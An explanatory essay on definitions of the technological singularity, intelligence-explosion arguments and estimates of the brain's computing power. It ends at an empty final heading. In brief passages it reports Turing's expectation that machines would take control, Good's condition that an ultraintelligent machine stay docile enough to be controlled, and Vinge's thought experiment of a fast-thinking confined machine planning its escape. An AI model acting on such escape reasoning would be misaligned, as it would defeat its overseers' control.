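# Is the singularity defined by machines matching the human brain's computing power, and which milestones count?

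## What is the singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change is too fast or too strange for anyone to predict from what came before. Most writers on the subject expect an intelligence greater than ours, usually in the form of computers, to drive that change. A common and more concrete description is that the singularity is the moment when computers match or pass the processing power of the human brain. Engineers can measure processing power, so on that description someone could in principle date the singularity. The idea took shape between 1951 and 1993 in a handful of short texts, whose writers did not all mean the same thing by it.

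The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for a region of spacetime where gravity makes matter infinitely dense (Danaylov, 2012, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*). Applied to history, the word is a metaphor for a point where the usual rules no longer apply.

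### Von Neumann's remark

The singularity metaphor was first recorded in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on game theory, quantum mechanics and early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence and mentioned neither computers nor machine minds. He was paraphrasing, so the word "singularity" may be his own.

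Von Neumann's essay from the same years, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), makes it clearer what worried him. He argued that industry had until then coped with its own growth by spreading over more of the Earth. Faster machinery had mostly enlarged the territory each operation affected rather than shortened the time it took, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. By the 1950s there was little territory left. His sharpest example was nuclear weapons, which left a country of ordinary size without the room or the time to defend itself. He blamed the crisis on the speed of progress and its probable further acceleration. His theory is about technology accelerating on a planet of fixed size, with humans still doing the inventing.

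### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of machine minds had entered the discussion separately, through the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He considered the danger remote, but thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he presented on a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. In a passage that Danaylov quotes, Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

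The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in two sentences, which come apart into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
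3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good therefore wrote, in his best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

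By definition, a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task also surpasses every human engineer. The move from the third step to the fourth is less secure. A machine that outdoes human designers might produce one better successor, but the next improvement might be much harder. Good gave no figures, but a made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a better one, the second takes one year, and each later design takes half as long as the one before. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many generations follow, so "explosion" is a fair word. If each design instead takes twice as long as the one before, progress becomes slower and slower, even though every machine is better than the one before it. Good's premises are consistent with both outcomes.

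Good did answer a different objection, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Writers now call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system improves either itself or its successors, and the improved system does so again.

An earlier version of the argument comes closer to setting a hardware threshold. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined building a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and having it design a better one. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. But Good gave no figure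 for the critical size, and in 1965 he defined his machine entirely by what it could do.

Good also distinguished human-level intelligence from ultraintelligence, which later writers often treat as one. B. V. Bowden, a British computing specialist, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

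Bowden was describing what is now called human-level AI, a system that does the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others call superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Good guessed that the gap between the two was small. Someone who thinks it is large can expect human-level AI without expecting an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Good's dates were certainly too early, since he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

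### Vinge's definition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. Good had never used the word for these ideas. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. The column compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which no outsider can see into. The subject mattered to him as a novelist because writers could no longer write believable stories about the far future if minds beyond their understanding were going to run it.

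Vinge (1993) gave the fullest statement ten years later, at a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Technology would bring it about by creating entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge saw four ways this might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. A person's connection to a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

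Only one of the four routes is AI in the usual sense. Vinge called the routes that build on human beings intelligence amplification, and thought they were probably easier because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test of the day. The biological route is the only one that does not depend largely on better computers, so on Vinge's definition a singularity could in principle arrive without any machine that rivals a brain.

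Vinge's argument about what would follow rests on speed. Animals adapt to new problems roughly as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would be faster still, and it could work on creating more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's version lacks this assumption, which is what makes successive design times shrink. Vinge's comparison with evolution is an analogy and doesn't prove that the times would keep shrinking. It does mark the break with von Neumann's picture, in which human reaction times still set the pace.

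AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman intellect, but Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He thought Good had described the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

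Later writers used the word more broadly. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the definitions into three schools, which Danaylov lists as accelerating change, the event horizon (a limit past which nobody can predict) and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the event horizon. Danaylov thinks he belongs equally to the intelligence explosion, and the 1993 essay supports this, because Vinge also calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the term, defined it mainly by the pace of change.

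### Speed and ability

None of these definitions includes a number of calculations per second. But the popular description is based on one, so the units need explaining.

A computer carries out simple operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and its speed is the number of operations it completes per second. Older sources give speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one step of a program. Today the usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which covers only arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. Because the two units measure different things, conversions between them are rough. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10⁶ for a million and 10¹² for a trillion. Two machines "three orders of magnitude" apart differ in speed by a factor of 10³, or a thousand.

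Bostrom's 1997 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* mentions a $94 million computer that the US government had ordered for testing its nuclear weapons stockpile. The computer could perform 3 trillion (3 × 10¹²) operations per second, or 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) if each operation counts as one instruction. A person doing one addition per second without sleeping would need about 95,000 years to match one second of the computer's work.

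Computing speed, measured in operations per second, is easy to confuse with a total number of operations. In a day, the same machine would perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. AI researchers use such a total, called training compute, to describe how much calculation went into training a model. This total is separate from the operations per second needed to run the model afterwards.

Brain-level computation is the estimated number of operations per second that a human brain performs, or that would be enough to do what a brain does. A machine that reaches this figure has achieved hardware parity, but it may still be unable to do everything a brain can. Turing explained in 1951 that a computer needs enough speed, enough storage and a suitable programme to imitate a brain. He thought the computers of the day "may well have the speed", but he wanted at least a hundred times the storage of the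 Manchester computer, then one of the few in existence. Nobody knew how to write the programme. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to write.

Good was also wary of comparing raw rates. He expected computers to gain about a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulses per second, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do a vast number of things at once, as the brain does. He also allowed that the comparison could overstate what a computer needs. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may spend many of its operations on redundancy, and a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer.

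Methods matter as much as hardware. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes about a million additions, but multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result gives the same answer in two steps. In AI, such improvements are called algorithmic progress, and they let a slower machine do what previously took a faster one. Breadth also matters. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any human but can do almost nothing else. It is an extreme case of a narrow system, which performs well at a task or family of tasks but cannot transfer the skill elsewhere.

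In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version of his essay for the *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that only runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different quality of thought, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

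"The singularity" could mean either machines reaching brain-level computation or an intelligence explosion. Brain-level computation is a rate, so once people agree on a figure for the brain, an engineer can check whether a given machine reaches it. No speed test on a single machine could detect an intelligence explosion, because it is a process that runs through successive generations of machines.

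## Is matching the brain's computing power the definition, or a step on the way?

Hardware parity, the moment when a machine reaches brain-level computation, could be connected with the singularity in four ways:

- It could be the definition. The singularity has then happened as soon as some machine runs at the brain's rate, whatever the machine is doing.
- It could be a necessary condition, so that no singularity can happen without it.
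- It could be a sufficient condition, so that the singularity is a separate event but reliably follows.
- It could be a marker for dating a forecast. Computing speed is fairly easy to project, so a forecaster works out the year of hardware parity and then allows some time for everything else.

Vinge and Kurzweil, who did most to spread the idea of the singularity, both used hardware trends to set their dates, but they treated parity with the brain's computing power as a precondition, not the definition. To see the difference, suppose a government builds a computer with ten times the brain's computing power, uses it only to forecast the weather, and nothing else of note happens for fifty years. If parity is the definition, the singularity has happened. The example is consistent with the view that parity is merely necessary for a singularity. It would disprove the view that parity is sufficient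 to bring one about, along with any forecast that counted forward from parity to a singularity within those fifty years.

### Hardware as a precondition

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called it "probably foolish" to hope for human-equivalent intelligence before engineers had hardware as powerful as a human brain. He thought it possible, though farfetched, that weaker hardware might support a human-equivalent mind that ran more slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, such a mind would need nearly three years to do a day's thinking. Strictly, then, his hardware condition applies only to intelligence that works at human speed.

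He thought it much more likely that the software would lag behind the hardware. Writing it would take false starts and experiments, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than the brain. This rules out parity as his definition, because it implies a period of unknown length in which computers have passed the brain's computing power but the singularity has not happened.

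Vinge based his range of dates, 2005 to 2030, on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades. But at a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, some participants conjectured that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed. Vinge wrote that if they were right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work, leaving impressive machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

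Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) considered the possibility that brain-level hardware might not be enough, because the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Hardware that improved a millionfold, from 10⁶ to 10¹², would then make software only twice as effective, because the logarithm (the exponent, for a power of ten) would rise from 6 to 12. Engineers could far exceed the brain's computing rate and still lack useful software to run. Vinge offered the rule as a "maybe", and still thought the singularity was the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe.

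In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. Software mattered as well, and he expected engineers to get it by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods.

Some people working on AI came closer to treating brain-level computing power as sufficient. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), AI theorist Marcus Hutter attributed the revived hope of human-level AI to the belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power within 20 to 30 years and that software "will not lag far behind". The claim about software needs its own evidence, because a chart of computer speeds can support the hardware prediction but doesn't show how long the programming will take.

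### Where the date 2045 comes from

Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace of change. In 2001 he described it as technological change fast and deep enough to be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In *A singularity q + a*, written to accompany his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century, far surpass it, and merge with human bodies and brains. He then asked whether that was the singularity and answered, "No, that's just the precursor." He expected the singularity later, in 2045, when machines would be redesigning themselves so quickly that people without enhancements could no longer follow technical progress.

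Defining the singularity by the pace of change doesn't tell us when it will happen, so computing power is used to help estimate a date. Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. He expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010 and $1,000 worth of hardware to reach it by 2020. He therefore expected brain-level computation to be affordable for individuals 25 years before the singularity.

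AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) how Kurzweil got from 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain to the year 2045. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by ten billion people (10¹⁰) gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all living human brains. Kurzweil assumed that by 2030 the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, which he multiplied by the computing power $1,000 would buy.

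| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Purchases of $1,000 per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New capacity built per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all living human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity as a multiple of all brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

On these figures, the computers built each year in the early 2030s would match the combined brainpower of all humans. Kurzweil decided against calling that the singularity because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not be profound enough, though a billion times as much brainpower would be enough.

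The choice of a billion rather than a thousand is a judgement about how much is enough, and AI Impacts found no explanation for it in the book. A billionfold might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive ought to have happened, but it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive.

The choice of threshold has a fairly small effect on the date. Computing per dollar has to double about every five or six months for $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by 2045. At that rate, raising the threshold from a thousandfold to a trillionfold would move the date from around 2037 to around 2050.

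The rate is harder to defend. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computing per dollar was doubling about once a year, which makes a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that pace, the billionfold increase would arrive in the early 2060s. For it to arrive by 2045, the doubling time has to keep shrinking. Kurzweil believed it had been shrinking for a century. In 2001 he put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year at the time he was writing.

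AI Impacts pointed out two further gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compared the computers built in one year with all the brains alive, when he should have counted all the computers in use. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. More importantly, he argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never converted this growth into years and compared it with the growth of hardware. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

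Kurzweil changed his definition somewhat in 2024. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he described people merging with AI by extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which would give them "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". He wrote that this event is what he means by the singularity. Of all his statements, this one comes closest to including computing power in the definition. But it compares an enhanced person with the same person without the enhancement, and an increase of millions of times goes far beyond matching the brain. A data centre with the power of a million brains wouldn't meet the definition unless people had joined their minds to it.

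Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date for the merger and 2029 for human-level AI. In remarks on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that in 1999 he had estimated the 2029 date from figures on how much computing a dollar buys. He therefore based that date on hardware as well.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

If human-level AI is only the precursor, something has to carry events beyond it. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this part of the argument most closely. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, would be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

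1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he made exceptions for cases where a disaster, a ban or unwillingness stops the work. Brain-level hardware is relevant mainly to the first premise, and he doubted that it was decisive even for that one. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck. In 2010 nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to dates.

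The extension premise shows that brain-level performance can be far from superintelligence. The most literal way to turn computing power into a mind is brain emulation, simulating a particular brain closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. A successful emulation would count as AI. But Chalmers observed that, beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain without making it more intelligent. Reaching AI+ takes a method that its makers can improve, such as a learning algorithm, though emulated researchers running at high speed might help find one.

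More computing power would make an emulation faster. Chalmers assumed that speed alone does not increase intelligence, which is close to Vinge's distinction between weak superhumanity (a human-like mind running fast) and strong superhumanity (a better kind of mind). Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running at high speed. A thousand times the computing power would only make it think a dog's thoughts sooner. Speed alone could still matter a great deal. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner has about 19,000 years to plan an escape. For this reason, he doubted that anyone could safely confine even a weakly superhuman machine. But he thought that too many speculations stopped at the weak kind, and that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come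 from thinking about the strong kind.

Chalmers's amplification premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He still found the thesis plausible, partly because small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design.

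Both series could begin with the same machine on the same chips, so measuring its speed wouldn't show which one would follow. The process might also begin below the human level. Chalmers noted that it could start with a system far less intelligent than a person, if that system could design a significantly better one and the improvement continued. He knew of no clear example apart from human beings, so he left this as a possibility. If he is right that it could happen, parity isn't strictly necessary either.

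Faster hardware plays its largest part in what Chalmers called the speed explosion, in which AI systems of human ability design new chips that make the systems themselves faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the process reaches its limit after four years. Yudkowsky published this argument in 1996 and put the singularity at 2021, though he later marked the page obsolete and stopped endorsing it. Even in this argument, the acceleration starts when machines can do the work of chip designers. More recent writers have described a runaway that needs no new chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* includes a "software" explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and those improvements alone are enough to make progress accelerate.

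### Rival schools and models

Chalmers took the intelligence explosion to be the core sense of "singularity". He also recognised a looser sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Yudkowsky had already objected to mixing such meanings. In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he gave each of his three schools a modest core claim and a strong claim.

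The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technology helps create more technology, so the future will bring more change than the past did. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let people predict fairly precisely when future technologies will arrive. The core claim of the event horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing as well as it does. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process quickly reaches superintelligence.

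The three core claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky showed this by imagining someone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending today's hardware curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the event horizon is real, no such prediction is possible. If the intelligence explosion is real, the curve is wrong, because the new minds will greatly speed up progress.

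Kurzweil's 2045 date has the same difficulty. He expected human-level AI by 2029, then extended his price curve another sixteen years to date the singularity. He would reply that his curve already includes acceleration. That answer holds only if machine engineers improve computers at the rate he extrapolated from human engineers.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, none of which is hardware parity with the brain. They include those of Yudkowsky's three schools, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and the point where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

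One of the models in his survey does resemble machines overtaking the brain. In the "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. People barely notice the rise until it crosses the narrow range of human intelligence, and then machines seem to leap ahead, which is dramatic for those living through it. But the machines improve no faster after the crossing than before, so this model doesn't contain a singularity if the word means a runaway.

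The runaway models turn on a different quantity. Sandberg discussed the equation

X′ = gXᵠ

where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, and knowledge stays finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a definite date. Take a stock of 1 and a g of 0.05 per year. After ten years, the stock is about 1.6 if φ is 1 and exactly 2 if φ is 2, so the two worlds still look much alike. After nineteen years the stocks are 2.6 and 20. In the twentieth year the second passes every limit.

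Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg treated an infinite result as a sign that some factor outside the equation must take over, in an abrupt change of regime. Which of the two futures occurs depends on whether φ is greater than 1, and a benchmark comparing a computer with a brain does not measure φ.

### How the short version arose

Popular accounts have often defined the singularity as the moment machines overtake humans, leaving out what follows. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future*, about *TIME* magazine's 2011 profile of Kurzweil, explained it as the point at which the progress of machines will supersede that of humans. Chalmers uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion, but an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) post about one of his talks called it "the alleged moment when artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence".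 Futurism's undated *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* contains both the fuller and the shortened version. It reports Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for a billionfold expansion of human intelligence, then describes the singularity as the point when technology leads to machines smarter than people.

Some research papers do this too. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI and legal reasoning, lists three competing definitions: reaching human intelligence, surpassing it, and an intelligence explosion. It accepts the first as enough for its purposes. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls machines exceeding human intelligence the "weak" singularity. It recommends a stronger definition, under which machine intelligence grows without limit, so that nobody mistakes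 an ordinary event for a singularity.

All of these versions still refer to intelligence. The shift to processing power comes from an argument for dating the singularity, which the futurist David Wood described in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. A forecaster estimates the brain's computing power, projects how much computing power $1,000 will buy, and finds that a $1,000 computer will match all human brains combined by about 2045. A reader who remembers this method but forgets that it was meant to estimate a date will think the singularity is the point at which computers reach that level of power.

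There is still a reasonable case for defining the singularity as machines matching the brain's computing power. Engineers can measure computing power, whereas people could argue for years about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Forecasts based on this definition can also be roughly right about the decade even if they badly misjudge the brain's computing power, since Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a factor of 100 in the cost of computing changes his dates by only about six years. The price of brain-level computation could also matter in practice. Sandberg concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental ability can be copied like software, and cheap hardware would make more copies affordable. Wood grants that the hardware argument has helped make the public aware of the subject.

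He nonetheless lists four flaws in it as a forecasting method. Transistors are no longer shrinking as quickly as they did. Advances in software follow no simple curve. A single breakthrough can lead to far more progress than anyone expected, as happened with neural networks around 2012. And technology depends on a stable society, which is not guaranteed. A defender could answer some of these objections by giving the date a wide margin of error.

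Matching the brain's computing power would be a poor definition of the singularity even if we could measure that power exactly. Yudkowsky considered a definition that placed the singularity at the moment of fastest technological progress, and asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition. The same question applies to the day a computer matches the brain's operations per second. People care about the singularity because of unpredictability, runaway improvement and the loss of human control, and none of these follows from processing speed without further claims about software and about machines that improve machines. Knowing the exact day of hardware parity would not alone give a forecaster grounds for expecting the next day to be any different.

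## How much computing does a human brain do?

No one can measure a brain's computing speed directly, so researchers infer every estimate from something else, such as the size of the eye's nerve tissue, the number of connections between neurons, or the brain's energy use. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. The best-known ones lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁹, and a reader can reproduce them with a few multiplications.

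A human brain has roughly 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons, cells that send electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Most are on dendrites, the branching extensions on which a neuron receives signals.

### Scaling up from the eye

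The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned in three steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
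2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec has also used a ratio of 75,000, which gives 75 million MIPS and changes little. His choice to scale by volume matters much more. The same paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions per second, a hundred times less than scaling by volume.

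He checked his figure against the chess computer Deep Blue and against the brain's memory. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which would put the brain at about 100 million MIPS, in line with his figure. But the memory check depends on the guess of one byte per synapse, and a brain need not have the same ratio of memory to speed as a computer.

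Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. A neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, so Moravec accepted that his figure was probably too low to simulate individual neurons. He meant it for very efficient programs that would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### Counting the signals

Kurzweil gave two figures for two kinds of simulation. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a "functional simulation", which reproduces what each region of the brain does. This is the figure behind his date of 2045. A simulation that also captured the important behaviour of every neuron and every connection would need more:

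10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

The last two inputs are the most uncertain. If each connection carries one signal per second instead of a hundred, the total falls to 10¹⁷. If each signal also takes ten calculations instead of a thousand, the total falls to 10¹⁵. Both lower values are within the range experts consider reasonable.

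*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest survey of the evidence. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods for estimating this number.

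The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce the signals they send. Carlsmith thought neurons fire about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike received, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For determining when each neuron fires, he allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which also totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would plausibly fit in the same range. He guessed that other kinds of signalling, including chemicals that spread between cells and the activity of non-neuronal cells called glia, would add little because they are slower, less precise or less common. He gave this method the most weight.

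The functional method estimates the computing needed for a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, then scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did. The retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. If this job occupies 0.1 per cent of the brain, and doing it as well as a person takes 100 times as much computing, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith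 called his inputs "very made-up", and varying those two guesses gave him a range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing needed to match a brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer with that power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ if it used today's circuit designs for multiplication. The brain's requirement could still be higher, because brains need not work by operations that resemble FLOPs, and in theory a computer can carry out very complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thought this unlikely, partly because several of the experts were confident that the requirement is far below these limits.

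The communication method estimates the brain's computing from how quickly information moves around it. Processors sit idle without data, so a well-designed system should have roughly as much computing power as its connections can keep busy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano loosely estimated the brain's internal traffic and found it no greater than that of a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain might then need no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly and had not checked the numbers.

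AI Impacts developed the communication approach further, using a benchmark called TEPS, or traversed edges per second. A computer running the benchmark searches a network of points joined by lines, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows each second. In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse can count as following one edge. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

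Supercomputers perform a fairly constant 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains do the same, this estimate converts to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio holds for brains. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* recommends the measure as a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation. It is only partly independent, because the calculation uses the same synapse counts and firing rates as the mechanistic method.

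### What "enough" means

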